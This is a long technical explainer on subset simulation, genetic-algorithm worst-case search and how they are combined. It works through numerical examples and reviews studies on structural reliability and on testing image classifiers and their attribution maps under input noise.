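One of Breitung's counterexamples has two independent standard normal inputs, and failure means $u_1 > 4$ or $u_2 > 5$. The true probability is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and 99% of it comes from $u_1 > 4$. With the sign reversed so that it rises towards failure, the score is the larger of two parts, $s = \max\{a(u_1),\, b(u_2)\}$, where

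$$a(u_1) = \begin{cases} 0.1\,u_1 - 0.85 & u_1 \le 3.5\\ u_1 - 4 & u_1 > 3.5\end{cases}
\qquad
b(u_2) = \begin{cases} u_2 - 2.3 & u_2 \le 2\\ 0.1\,u_2 - 0.5 & u_2 > 2.\end{cases}$$

The first part rises slowly and then quickly, and the second does the opposite. An input with $u_1 = 3.7$ is 0.3 away from failure and scores −0.3. An input with $u_2 = 2.5$ is 2.5 away but scores −0.25, so the algorithm ranks it higher.

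With $\rho = 0.1$, the first level is about −0.685, and roughly half of the survivors lie on each side. The second level is about −0.267, which an input can pass with $u_2 > 2.33$ or $u_1 > 3.73$. Only 0.95% of the inputs above that level pass it through $u_1$. With 500 samples per level, as in Breitung's tests, 50 samples survive, and an average of only 0.47 are on the $u_1$ side, which holds nearly all of the failure probability. Most runs therefore lose that side, continue towards $u_2 = 5$ and report about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 110 times too low. Breitung's plot shows the samples moving in this direction. With 10,000 samples per level, nine or ten survivors would be on the $u_1$ side and the problem would largely disappear, but a tester who sees only the small run has no reason to enlarge it.

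An image classifier's score has the same form. It is the largest of several gaps, one for each wrong class. The wrong class that comes closest to being predicted under mild noise may not be the one predicted most often when the classifier fails.

Stretching the entire score does not change the estimate, because the algorithm uses only the ranking of the samples. Stretching one part relative to another can change which samples survive, even though the failure event stays the same. Breitung illustrates this with a failure event that occurs when $u_1 > 5$ or $u_2 < -4$, and an S-shaped second part of the score. The reported estimate is $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, while the true value is about $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. However, the formula as printed should not produce this error. At the centre, its second part is −0.5 and its first is −5, so the ranking depends only on $u_2$ until $u_1$ exceeds 4.5,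 and the samples should move in the correct direction, towards $u_2 = -4$. Multiplying the second part by 20 would produce the error Breitung describes.

Another test has four equally probable failure regions, one in each corner of the plane. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four regions nine times, three of them 29 times, two 11 times and only one once. Runs that miss regions can still estimate the probability correctly in this case, although Breitung expects them to underestimate it. The four corners are mirror images, so at each level the same fraction of samples passes in every corner, and the product of these fractions is right even if all the samples are in one corner. The tester still misses some kinds of failure. Losing a region distorts the estimate when the fractions that pass the later levels are different there, as in the two-part example.

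### A region that the score does not reveal

A simpler constructed case shows how a wrong estimate can look convincing. The input $X$ is a single standard normal variable, and the model fails if $X$ is above 5 or below −4. The score is $X - 5$ everywhere except below −4, where it jumps to the failure threshold. The score of an input at −3.9 therefore doesn't indicate that a failure is close.

The true probability is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, almost all of it from the region below −4. In a run with $N = 1{,}000$, the chance that no sample in the first population falls below −4 is $(1 - 3.17\times10^{-5})^{1000}$, or about 97%. A run with no such sample keeps the samples with the largest $X$, and its chains would have to jump more than five units in one step to reach the region below −4. The run ends at 5 and gives an estimate of about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$.

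The estimate is too low by a factor of 110, but nothing in the output looks wrong. The levels rise smoothly, the chains mix well, and the error formula with $\gamma = 3$ gives a relative error of about 0.45. Repeating the run is unlikely to help, since there is a 73% chance that ten runs all miss the region and agree with one another. A plot of the score against its probability would not show a kink either. According to Breitung, a textbook on subset simulation recommends looking for a kink as a warning sign in a different kind of difficult case.

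In the other 3% of runs, usually one sample in the first population falls below −4. It already counts as a failure, so it is kept at every level, and its descendants multiply tenfold each time. After two levels they make up a tenth of the population, and the run stops with an estimate of about $10^{-3}$, which is 30 times too high. The method is unbiased, and the average over all runs is close to the true probability, but hardly any single run is.

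Breitung concludes that testers should use subset simulation only when a different method can confirm the result. As an alternative, Breitung suggests searching directly for the failure points closest to the centre, where the input density is highest, but acknowledges that this search also has to start from several places to find them all.

### What the remedies can detect

One option is to stop relying on the shape of the score. Rashki, Faes and colleagues acknowledge in *Asymptotic subset simulation* that the Markov chains may not reach the important failure regions. They describe a version of subset simulation that replaces the score levels with enlarged copies of the failure event. An input $u$ belongs to the copy with scale $\lambda$ if the model fails at $u/\lambda$, which is further from the centre than $u$ when $\lambda$ is below 1. The scale rises in steps to 1, where the copy is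 the original event.

This solves the constructed example. At $\lambda = 0.25$, an input counts as failing if it is above 1.25 or below −1. About 26% of draws qualify, most on the side that the ordinary score misses. As $\lambda$ grows, both boundaries move outwards and the samples move with them.

But the copies must be nested, and Rashki and colleagues warn that they may not be when the failure region is an island surrounded by safe inputs. If the model failed only between −4.5 and −4, the copy at $\lambda = 0.25$ would run from −1.125 to −1 and the copy at $\lambda = 0.5$ from −2.25 to −2, so they would not overlap. For noise on a photograph, a scale of 0.25 also means testing the network on noise four times as strong, and the failures there may have little to do with failures under the original noise. Rashki and colleagues also save runs by fitting a curve to the first few levels and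 extrapolating to $\lambda = 1$, but this cannot reveal a failure region that only appears at later levels.

Another approach is to let several groups of samples explore separately. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) introduces subset adaptive importance sampling, which replaces the Markov chains with a set of normal distributions and draws samples from each. At each level, the algorithm selects the best samples from every distribution separately, so that no single distribution can supply all the selected samples. It assigns each sample to the distribution most likely to have produced it, then moves and reshapes the distributions to fit their samples. As in any importance sampling, weights correct for the change of distribution.

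Helal and Elvira tested the method on a problem with four failure regions and a failure probability of about $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$. With six distributions and 200 draws from each per level, the typical relative error was 0.035. An older combination of subset simulation and importance sampling, which uses a single distribution, had an error of 0.212, but with only 200 draws per level, a sixth as many. When the new method also used 200 draws per level, split equally among four distributions, its error was 0.159. With two distributions of 200 draws each, its error was 0.336, worse than the older method's, so the tester needs some idea of how many regions to expect.

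The same older method gave $5.6 \times 10^{-12}$ instead of $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ on a linear problem with 80 inputs, while the new method gave $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$. Helal and Elvira did not test ordinary subset simulation, which handles linear problems with 1,000 inputs well, so this result does not show an advantage over it. Their tests stop at 100 inputs. A photograph with 3,072 pixel values would require estimating about 4.7 million separate entries in the full covariance matrix of each distribution.

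The method is good at keeping regions that its samples have already approached. But it ranks samples by score, so it finds a region like the one below −4 only if a draw lands there by chance. Its starting positions can make that more likely. For example, a normal distribution centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1 puts 0.13% of its draws below −4, 43 times the share under the input distribution. With thousands of inputs, there are too many directions for a few starting positions to cover.

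A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the score that can make a thorough search practical when the real model is slow. Bect and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Subset simulation runs on the surrogate, and the algorithm runs the real model only where a new result should most reduce the uncertainty about which inputs lie above the current level. On a problem with a failure probability of $5.6 \times 10^{-9}$, this method reached a relative error of about 10% with an average of 63 runs of the real model. If each run took one second, the whole calculation would take about three minutes, compared with 19 hours for ordinary subset simulation.

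The saving depends on a smooth score and few inputs; the three test problems had two or six inputs. The surrogate can also make a wrong prediction with low estimated uncertainty when a sudden failure lies between the evaluated points. It helps that the algorithm spreads its first points over the input range instead of drawing them in proportion to their probability. For a standard normal input, the range is −4.26 to 4.26, so one of the first five points could fall below −4. Bect and colleagues recommend several passes with increasingly strict accuracy requirements to make sure the algorithm has not missed a type of failure.

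The remaining remedy, a larger first population, is the only one that works however misleading the score is. About 95,000 independent draws give a 95% chance of at least one below −4. If the estimate of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ were right, that many draws would contain only 0.03 failures on average, so a single failure would be strong evidence of a missed region. Zuev notes that engineers often use simple Monte Carlo to check other methods for this reason, despite the computation it takes. If the 95,000 draws contain no failure, the $3/N$ rule gives an upper limit of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ on the total failure probability, including any missed regions. Lowering that limit to $10^{-9}$ would take three billion draws. A tester who reports a smaller probability than the draws can support is assuming that the score led the search to every important failure region.

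## How does a genetic algorithm search under constraints, and how can it be combined with subset simulation?

A genetic algorithm looks for the worst failure by repeatedly ranking a population of candidates with a *fitness function*, copying the better ones, mixing their parts and making small random changes. It works even when this function has no usable gradient.

### One generation in numbers

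Take noise on four pixels of the cat photograph, measured in steps of 1/255. Each pixel may change by at most 8 steps. As a second constraint, the sizes of the four changes may add up to at most 20. Suppose the score is

$$s = -4 + 0.2a - 0.1b + 0.3c + 0.1d,$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the four changes. The algorithm has no access to this formula and can only run the model. With the formula, we can work out that the highest score within both constraints is 0.4, for example at (8, −4, 8, 0).

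*Initialisation* creates the first population, usually at random. According to Liang and Wong (2000), in *Evolutionary Monte Carlo*, populations range from several tens of candidates to several thousand. This one has four:

| Candidate | Changes | Total change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2, 3, −1) | 12 | −2.2 |
| B | (−2, −5, 7, 4) | 18 | −1.4 |
| C | (8, −7, 6, 5) | 26 | 0.6 |
| D | (1, 4, −3, 6) | 14 | −4.5 |

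A candidate is *feasible* if it satisfies the constraints. C has the highest score, but it is infeasible because its total change is over 20.

*Selection* chooses the parents. In a tournament, two candidates are compared and the better one becomes a parent. Here each candidate enters two tournaments, and any feasible candidate beats any infeasible one. If A is paired with D and then B, while C is paired with B and then D, the winners are A, B, B and D. Roulette-wheel selection, a common alternative, picks candidates at random, with better chances for fitter ones. With weights of $e^s$, the feasible candidates A, B and D would have chances of 30%, 67% and 3%.

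*Crossover* recombines two parents. Cutting A and B after the second number and swapping the ends gives (6, 2, 7, 4) and (−2, −5, 3, −1), with scores of −0.5 and −3.1. The first child combines A's large first change with B's large third change, and scores better than either parent. Cutting B and D after the first number gives (−2, 4, −3, 6) and (1, −5, 7, 4), with scores of −5.1 and −0.8.

*Mutation* makes small random changes. If it turns the 2 in the first child into −1, the child becomes (6, −1, 7, 4) and its score rises to −0.2. The best four of the parents and children then form the next generation. The highest feasible score has risen from −1.4 to −0.2 in one round. A later mutation that raises the 6 to 7 would bring the score to 0, where the classifier fails.

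*Termination* comes when the computing budget runs out or when several generations in a row bring no improvement.

Crossover works well here because each pixel contributes separately to the score. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel can depend on the others, so a combination of two good halves may be worse than either parent. Liang and Wong consider crossover the key to the method's power, but also the reason its behaviour is hard to analyse.

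### Keeping the search within its constraints

Some constraints are easy to enforce. For example, a mutation that stays within the 8-step limit keeps a candidate inside the norm ball. A constraint on the model's behaviour, such as "the classification must stay correct", is harder because the tester has to run the model to check it.

The simplest approach is to reject every infeasible candidate and generate another. *Constraint-Handling* (2010), a set of lecture slides, calls this the "death penalty". It is practical if feasible candidates are common, but if only one random candidate in a million is feasible, the tester needs about a million attempts to find the first.

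A penalty lowers the fitness of infeasible candidates without excluding them. In the four-pixel example, the fitness could be the score minus $R$ times the amount by which the total change exceeds 20. With $R = 0.05$, candidate C has a fitness of $0.6 - 0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$ and beats every feasible candidate in the population. The search would end at (8, −8, 8, 8), whose fitness is 1.0 although its total change is 32. The best feasible candidate wins only if $R$ is above 0.1, and we can calculate this threshold only because we know the formula.

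A very large penalty can instead make the search settle on a poor feasible design. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) showed this on the design of a welded beam with four variables and five constraints. With a small penalty, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design in about 40,000 evaluations. With large penalties, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but in most cases the best one cost over 50% more than the true optimum. The first feasible candidate had such an advantage that its copies took over the population before the search found anything better.

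Deb's solution needs no penalty size. It compares candidates in pairs by three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The objective is the quantity to optimise, here the score. None of the rules compares a score with a violation, so the tester does not have to put the two on a common scale. The third rule also guides the search when no candidate in the population is feasible. On nine test problems, including the beam, this method repeatedly came closer to the optimum than earlier methods had.

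The search can still go in the wrong direction if violations do not shrink steadily towards the feasible region. The first feasible candidate can also take over the population, so Deb adds *niching*, which preserves diversity among the feasible candidates. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) uses niching to estimate probabilities in problems with several failure regions, where ordinary subset simulation may lose some of them.

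Huang and colleagues also rank feasible candidates first, by giving infeasible ones a negative fitness. That fitness does not measure how far a candidate is from satisfying the constraint, so when feasible candidates are rare, the search starts with a fitness function that rewards progress towards feasibility. It switches to severity once more than half of the population is feasible.

### A lower bound on the worst case

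The search returns a concrete input that anyone can check by running the model on it. If that input's severity is 0.3, the worst-case severity in the region is at least 0.3, but the search gives no upper bound on it. In the four-pixel example, a run that stopped at −0.2 would have found no failure, although the worst feasible candidate scores 0.4.

Searches often stop improving too early. *Learning Bayesian Networks from Incomplete Data with Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2013) describes *genetic drift*, in which most of the population gathers around one peak and the search practically ends. It also notes that little theory exists to predict how such algorithms will behave over the long term in a particular application. Repeating the search from different starting populations may find a worse failure, but even if every run finds the same worst failure, a worse one may still exist.

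The search also does not measure how probable a failure is. The $3/N$ limit for draws without a failure does not apply to the whole search, because later generations depend on earlier ones and do not follow the input distribution. The limit can apply only to the first generation, and only if the tester drew it from that distribution. If 60% of the final population fails, that figure mostly reflects how strongly the algorithm selects and how long it ran.

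### Why genetic moves distort a probability

Like a genetic algorithm, subset simulation keeps the best members of a population and perturbs copies of them, so mutation and crossover might seem able to replace its Markov chain.

If a standard normal variable is restricted to values between 2 and 6, about 6% of its values are above 3, because the normal density falls steeply. A genetic algorithm could start with a population that has this distribution and repeatedly mutate every member by adding a small random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If it accepts every mutation that stays between 2 and 6 and keeps the old value otherwise, a move from 2.5 to 3.5 is as likely as a move back. The flows between the two values then balance only when there are equally many members at each, so the population spreads out until it is uniform. The share above 3 becomes $(6-3)/(6-2)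 = 0.75$, more than 12 times too high.

The error is even larger when the algorithm sets its own levels. The top tenth of a uniform population between 2 and 6 lies above 5.6. The algorithm would estimate the conditional probability of passing that level as 0.1, but the correct value is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. The Metropolis–Hastings rule prevents this error by rejecting most moves into regions where the input density is much lower.

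If the input distribution is uniform, as with uniform noise in a norm ball, 0.75 is correct, because the Metropolis–Hastings rule then accepts every symmetric mutation that stays above the level.

But when a mutation falls outside the range, the tester must count the old value again. If the tester instead retries until a mutation lands inside, as the death penalty does, members near 2 or 6 move away more often than they should, and the population thins out there. For mutations of up to 1 in either direction, the share above 3 then settles at 0.79 instead of 0.75.

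Selection by fitness distorts even a uniform population. If larger values are fitter and a quarter of the members are below 3, the winner of a tournament between two random members is above 3 unless both are below it. The share above 3 therefore rises from 0.75 in the population to $1 - 0.25^2 = 0.94$ among the winners. Roulette-wheel selection in proportion to the value raises it to 0.84. Subset simulation avoids this distortion because it treats all survivors alike, however far above the level they are.

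Crossover can distort the result as well. Suppose an input consists of two values, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every combination except (0, 0) passes the current level. The three that pass are equally likely, so (1, 1) has a probability of 1/3. Crossover then builds each child from the first value of one random parent and the second value of another. Each value is 1 with probability 2/3, so a child is (1, 1) with probability 4/9 and (0, 0) with probability 1/9. After the tester discards the (0, 0) children, half of the rest are (1, 1). In a large population, ten rounds raise that share to about 85%.

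### Crossover with an acceptance rule

The last example can be repaired by swapping the second values of two parents and accepting either both children or neither. Crossing (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first child is below the level, so both children are rejected and the parents stay. Any other pair of parents produces children with the same two combinations, so the share of (1, 1) remains 1/3.

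Liang and Wong's *evolutionary Monte Carlo* uses a general form of this rule. It runs a population of Markov chains, each at its own "temperature". A high temperature flattens the distribution, which makes it easier for a chain to cross between separate regions. The chains mutate individually, exchange their states and undergo crossover. If crossover turns the states $x_i$ and $x_j$ into $y_i$ and $y_j$, the algorithm accepts both with probability $\min\{1, r\}$, where

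$$r = \exp\left\{-\frac{H(y_i)-H(x_i)}{t_i}-\frac{H(y_j)-H(x_j)}{t_j}\right\}\frac{T(x \mid y)}{T(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $H$ is the cost of a state, $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the temperatures, and $T(y \mid x)$ is the probability of choosing that pair and producing those children. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule applied to a whole population, so the long-run distribution is known.

When pixel noise is independent, swapping pixel values between two images only rearranges the factors in the product of their densities, so the product stays the same. If the tester picks the pairs at random, the crossover is valid whenever both children score above the level. Each crossover requires two runs of the model, and its usefulness depends mainly on how often both children score above the level.

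Large swaps are often rejected. Uniform crossover shuffles values at every position, and according to *Evolutionary Stochastic Search for Bayesian model exploration* (2010), it can cross regions of low probability but is likely to have a low acceptance rate. As an alternative, the paper uses a crossover that swaps strongly correlated variables as a group. Operators tailored to a problem may also lack the symmetry that makes $T$ easy to calculate, as happens in *A Parallel Evolutionary Multiple-Try Metropolis Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithm* (2020) with a crossover designed for dividing an area into regions.

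An acceptance rule does not ensure that an algorithm samples from a known distribution if the algorithm then selects the best candidates. In *Evolutionary Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Drugan and Thierens (2003) compared eight combinations of Markov chains and evolutionary search. Four sample from a known distribution, and the other four only look for a maximum. One of the latter accepts new candidates by a Metropolis rule but then keeps only the best of those accepted.

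For ordinary genetic algorithms, it is hard even to find out which distribution the population approaches. Lember and Watkins (2019), in *An evolutionary model that satisfies detailed balance*, explain that the flows between populations in earlier models of sexual reproduction generally do not balance. In their alternative, each step breeds one new member from the population and then removes one, with fitter members more likely to survive. The long-run probability of a population $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is

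$$P_n(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,P_\xi(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,w(x_1)\cdots w(x_n),$$

where $P_\xi$ is its probability under breeding alone, $w$ is the fitness and $Z_n$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Even with this formula, a type's share of the population is not its probability under the input distribution. Suppose breeding treats two types alike, but one is twice as fit. In a simple version of the model, the fitter type's share averages 2/3 in a population of one and 5/7 in a population of two. With the same breeding rule, its share approaches 1 as the population grows.

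Gideoni and Gal (2026), in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, interpret a common evolutionary search as an approximate Markov chain. The search makes several mutated copies of a candidate and continues from the best one. If the mutations are symmetric, the chain's implied target distribution is the reward raised to a very high power, without the input distribution as a factor.

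Gideoni and Gal use this to improve searches in which a language model proposes the candidates. They choose the next candidate with probability proportional to $R^\beta/p$, where $R$ is its reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours high rewards, and $p$ is the probability that the model would generate it. On 300 programming problems, their method solved about 30% with 50 generated programs per problem, while two standard evolutionary searches needed about 100 per problem to solve as many. Dividing by $p$ helps the search reach improbable solutions, but an estimate of how often the model produces a certain kind of output must count each output in proportion to $p$.

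### Running the two methods side by side

The easiest way to combine the two algorithms is to run each unchanged to answer a separate question, with neither using the other's output. Huang and colleagues do this for explanations of image classifiers.

A separate genetic algorithm search can also check whether subset simulation has missed a failure region. In the earlier example, the model fails above 5 or below −4, and most subset simulation runs miss the lower region. If the genetic algorithm draws its first 20 candidates uniformly at random from −6 to 6, each has a one in six chance of landing below −4, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. This advantage shrinks quickly in higher dimensions. If a failure required ten separate inputs to be below −4, only about one candidate in 60 million would meet that condition.

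A tester who finds such a failure should not simply add it to the samples of subset simulation. When a run's first population happens to contain such a sample, the estimate is about 30 times too high. This is rare in ordinary runs, but it would happen every time if the tester added the sample deliberately. The tester can instead use the failure to locate the region it came from, and then measure that region's probability separately.

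### Subset simulation as an optimiser

Subset simulation can also search for the maximum score, as a genetic algorithm does. When failure is impossible, its levels keep rising towards the highest possible score. This is a problem for a tester who wants the failure probability, but it is useful to someone looking for the maximum.

Li and Au (2010), in *Design optimization using Subset Simulation algorithm*, adapted this to engineering design. Li and Cao (2016), in *Matlab codes of Subset Simulation for reliability analysis and structural optimization*, describe how it works. The designer treats the dimensions of a structure as random, usually with normal distributions cut off at the permitted limits. The "failure event" is that a design is at least as good as the optimum. Its probability is zero if the optimum is a single point, but the designer only wants to find that point. The run ends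 when the samples are nearly identical or after a fixed number of levels.

Li and Au handle constraints by sorting designs in two stages. The first stage ranks designs by their largest constraint violation, which counts as zero for every feasible design. The second ranks designs with equal violations by their objective value. The levels therefore push the samples towards feasibility while feasible designs are scarce, and towards the optimum later. This ranking is close to Deb's three rules, but a Markov chain generates the new designs instead of crossover and mutation.

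Li and Au tested the method on three design problems and compared it with a genetic algorithm and two other searches. Li and Cao applied it to the design of a spring with three variables and four constraints. It found a feasible spring with a weight of 0.0127, in the problem's units, after 23,500 evaluations. They also tested it on a standard function with six minima and report a lowest value of −1.0136 after 2,900 evaluations. The true minimum is −1.0316, so the printed number probably has two digits swapped.

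Li and Cao argue that, in theory, the method can avoid local optima because it follows the distribution of the objective instead of its shape. This is doubtful when the number of samples is limited, because they may gather around a broad, moderately good region and lose a narrow one that contains the optimum, just as they can lose a failure region.

In larger tests, subset simulation was competitive with other optimisers but not clearly better. In *Truss Structure Optimization with Subset Simulation and Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Method*, Du, Dong and Li (2017) replaced the two-stage sorting with penalties that adapt during the search. They minimised the weight of four trusses, which are frameworks of connected bars. For a truss with 72 bars, they found a new best design of 379.6 pounds, while several competing designs exceeded the displacement limits. For one with 200 bars, their design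 slightly violated the constraints, and a different method found the best feasible design. The search also slowed near the constraints that limit the design, where the optimum usually lies. *Discrete Optimum Design for Truss Structures by Subset Simulation Algorithm* extends the method to discrete choices and reports designs as good as or better than those of other random searches.

The level probabilities in these runs don't measure real risk, because the designer invented the distribution. But for uniform noise in a norm ball, the search can use the real input distribution. A single run that continued past the failure threshold could then both estimate the failure probability and look for the worst case.

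The drawback of subset simulation is that it needs many levels when failures are very rare. For example, an attacker can defeat the simplified linear classifier with 3,072 pixel values using half the permitted noise, but the probability that random noise defeats it is about $10^{-545}$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 1,000 samples per level, reaching the first failure would take about 545 levels, or roughly half a million runs of the model. A search for the worst case doesn't need to pass through all these levels, so it can take larger steps.

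### A worst case inside a probability

The two methods can also handle different parts of one problem. *Slope Failure Probability at Critical Value of Safety Factor* (Neagoe and Popa, 2016) estimates how likely a nine-metre-high earth slope is to collapse when the soil's cohesion, friction angle and weight are uncertain. For a given soil, the slope could slide along many circular arcs. Each arc has a safety factor, the ratio of the forces holding the soil in place to those pulling it down. The slope fails if the lowest safety factor is 1 or less.

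Neagoe and Popa used a genetic algorithm to find the weakest arc for one soil, which is a worst-case problem. The algorithm ran 80 candidates for 15,000 generations, or about 1.2 million arcs per soil. They then used subset simulation to estimate how often a random soil has a lowest safety factor of 1 or less. Subset simulation needs thousands of soils, so running the genetic algorithm for each would have meant evaluating billions of arcs.

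Neagoe and Popa ran the genetic algorithm on 200 soils and trained a small neural network on 100 of the results to predict the lowest safety factor directly. Subset simulation then used only the network's predictions.

The estimated failure probability depended strongly on the level probability $\rho$. It averaged 0.0045 with $\rho = 0.5$, 0.0060 with $\rho = 0.2$ and 0.0131 with $\rho = 0.1$. The three runs with $\rho = 0.1$ gave 0.0129, 0.01295 and 0.0135, but they started from the same 2,000 soils, so their close agreement is weak evidence about the total error. The choice of $\rho$ should affect the precision of the estimate but not its average. Neagoe and Popa attribute the differences to the particular problem and conclude that a probability below 1.5% is reasonable.

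One possible cause is a change they made to the Markov chain. When their algorithm rejects a move, it tries up to five times before it counts the old sample again. They wanted fewer identical samples, but retrying makes samples near the level too scarce, as in the example with values between 2 and 6. That tends to make the next level look easier to pass and the estimate too high.

Simple Monte Carlo could have settled the question, because the event is not very rare and the network is fast. A random sample of 2,000 soils would contain about 9 failures if the failure probability were 0.0045, and about 26 if it were 0.0131. With 100,000 soils, the estimate would have a relative error of about 4% for a probability of 0.006.

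Counting would still give only the probability that the *network* predicts a failure. Near the failure threshold, a change of about 0.026 in the safety factor halves the probability. The network's average error was about 0.01, and an error of that size in the same direction for every soil near the threshold would put the probability off by about 30%. Its largest error in the validation tests was 0.143. Four of the five validation sets also shared half of their soils with the training data, so they are a weak test of how the network handles new soils.

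The genetic algorithm could also introduce error by missing the weakest arc. The safety factor would then be too high, and the network would learn that the slope is safer than it is. Repeated runs on the same soil gave the same lowest safety factor, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. This check is much stronger when the algorithm searches only the two coordinates of the arc's centre than it would be for an image with thousands of pixels.

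## What did the two methods find when applied together to explanations of image classifiers?

In the slope study, the genetic algorithm prepared the data for the probability estimate. Huang and colleagues instead run the two methods separately on the same networks under the same noise. They test *attribution maps*, pictures that show how much each pixel contributed to a classification. For the cat photograph, a sensible map would highlight the ears and whiskers.

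Many methods compute such a map. Gradient×Input, one of the simplest, multiplies each pixel value by the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with that pixel. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a reference, such as a black image, and the photograph. DeepLift also compares the photograph with a reference. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark whole regions. LIME and SHAP alter parts of the image many times and infer from the network's outputs which parts mattered, without needing gradients.

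### Two ways for a map to mislead

Noise may move the map's highlighted area from a cat's ears to the sofa while the classifier still answers "cat". We can call this a *changed-map failure*. In an *unchanged-map failure*, noise may change the answer to "fox" while the map still highlights the same ears and whiskers, so someone checking the map would see no sign of trouble. Testing for only one kind of failure would be easy to cheat. For example, a method that drew the same map for every image would never have a changed-map failure, but it would have an unchanged-map failure whenever noise changed the answer.

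Huang and colleagues compare two maps by their Pearson correlation, written PCC, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. They define the discrepancy as $D = 1/\text{PCC}$. With $s$ for the classification score, which is negative as long as the answer stays the same, the two failure events are

$$\hat F = \{\text{PCC} < 0.4 \text{ and } s < 0\}, \qquad \tilde F = \{\text{PCC} > 0.6 \text{ and } s \ge 0\}.$$

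Correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 count as neither changed nor unchanged. The thresholds come from a rule of thumb for interpreting correlations, and a user with stricter demands could choose others.

Using the reciprocal steers the search away from negative correlations, where the new map highlights what the old one played down. Such a map is arguably worse than an unrelated one. But $1/\text{PCC}$ grows without limit as the correlation falls towards 0 and becomes negative below it, so a search for the largest $D$ pushes the correlation towards 0 and not past it. The paper also states that $D$ is never negative. If that means that the program takes the absolute value, a completely reversed map gets the same $D$ as an unchanged one. The reported worst correlations for LIME, some as low as 0.00001, look like the results of a search that stops at zero.

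### A search and an estimate for each failure

The worst changed-map failure is the input in the norm ball with the largest $D$ among those whose predicted class stays the same. The worst unchanged-map failure is the input with the smallest $D$ among those whose predicted class changes. The genetic algorithm handles the two problems differently because one class constraint is much harder to satisfy than the other.

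Most noisy images keep their class, so the search for changed maps can start at once. The fitness is $I \cdot D$, where $I$ is 1 if the image keeps its class and −1 if its class changes. An image that keeps its class has a fitness of 10 if its correlation is 0.1 and 2 if its correlation is 0.5. Any image whose class changes has a negative fitness.

The search for unchanged maps first uses the classification score $s$ as its fitness, to find misclassified images. Once more than half of the population is misclassified, the fitness changes to $-I/D$, which equals the correlation for misclassified images and minus the correlation for the rest. The population then moves towards misclassified images whose maps have hardly changed.

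One printed formula can't be right. The paper selects parents by roulette wheel, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\mathcal F_i}{\sum_j \mathcal F_j},$$

which makes sense only if no fitness $\mathcal F_i$ is negative. Early in the search for misclassified images, all of them are. With scores of −4 and −1, the formula gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so it favours the candidate that is further from failure. With one fitness of 10 and one of −2, it gives 1.25 and −0.25, which are not probabilities at all. The search clearly does make progress in the experiments, so the program presumably shifts or ranks the values first.

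Subset simulation follows the same two routes. For changed maps, the levels are rising values of $I \cdot D$. For unchanged maps, the levels first raise $s$ until it reaches 0, and then raise the correlation among the misclassified images until it reaches 0.6. The estimate is therefore a product of two parts,

$$P(\tilde F) = P(s \ge 0)\; P(\text{PCC} > 0.6 \mid s \ge 0),$$

and an unchanged-map failure can never be more probable than a misclassification. For an ordinary network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average logarithms correspond to about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for misclassification and $2 \times 10^{-14}$ for an unchanged-map failure. Roughly one misclassified image in 1,300 keeps its map.

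The paper's acceptance rule for the Markov chain inverts the ratio of the two input densities. This is harmless here because the noise is uniform and the densities cancel. With Gaussian noise, a program that followed the printed rule would push the samples outwards and overestimate the failure probability.

### Half a million explanations

Huang and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs that they reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The radius of the ball was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA. For MNIST, the paper gives 0.3 in the description of the experiments but 0.1 in the table of models, a difference that could change the probabilities enormously. The paper defines the classification score as a gap between class probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but it reports values of up to 51, so the experiments evidently used logits.

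The genetic algorithm ran 1,000 candidates for 500 generations. Earlier studies of explanations had looked for the largest change with random sampling, so Huang and colleagues gave random sampling the same 500,000 explanations per image. For this comparison they measured the change in the map by its mean squared error and averaged the largest value over 100 images:

| Data set | Genetic algorithm | Random sampling | Ratio |
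|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.549 | 0.271 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.436 | 0.589 | 72 |
| CelebA | 3.204 | 0.013 | 246 |

The algorithm found values between 2 and 18 times higher than random sampling did on two older measures of the largest change, which it was not set up to maximise.

Random sampling is a weak baseline, though. None of its 500,000 samples uses the results of earlier ones, and the advantage over it grows with the number of pixels, as expected from the argument about random noise in high dimensions. A gradient-based attack would be a harder test. The genetic algorithm's main advantage is that it also works for LIME and SHAP, where there is no usable gradient. In tests on single images, it had mostly converged after 300 generations, and populations above 500 brought little improvement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of the paper that none of this guarantees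 finding the global worst case.

### Recounting the cost of subset simulation

The paper's efficiency claim rests on a table of six cases, each averaged over ten images. For changed-map failures on MNIST, which have a probability of about $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$, the table lists 15,000 samples for subset simulation and 11.3 million for simple Monte Carlo at the same relative error of 14%. Subset simulation would therefore need about 750 times fewer samples.

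The 15,000 samples come from six levels of 2,500 each. The main experiments also use 250 Markov chain moves per sample to refill each population, and every move requires a new classification and a new map. The paper's appendix gives the amount of computation as levels times moves per sample times samples, but the table leaves out the moves.

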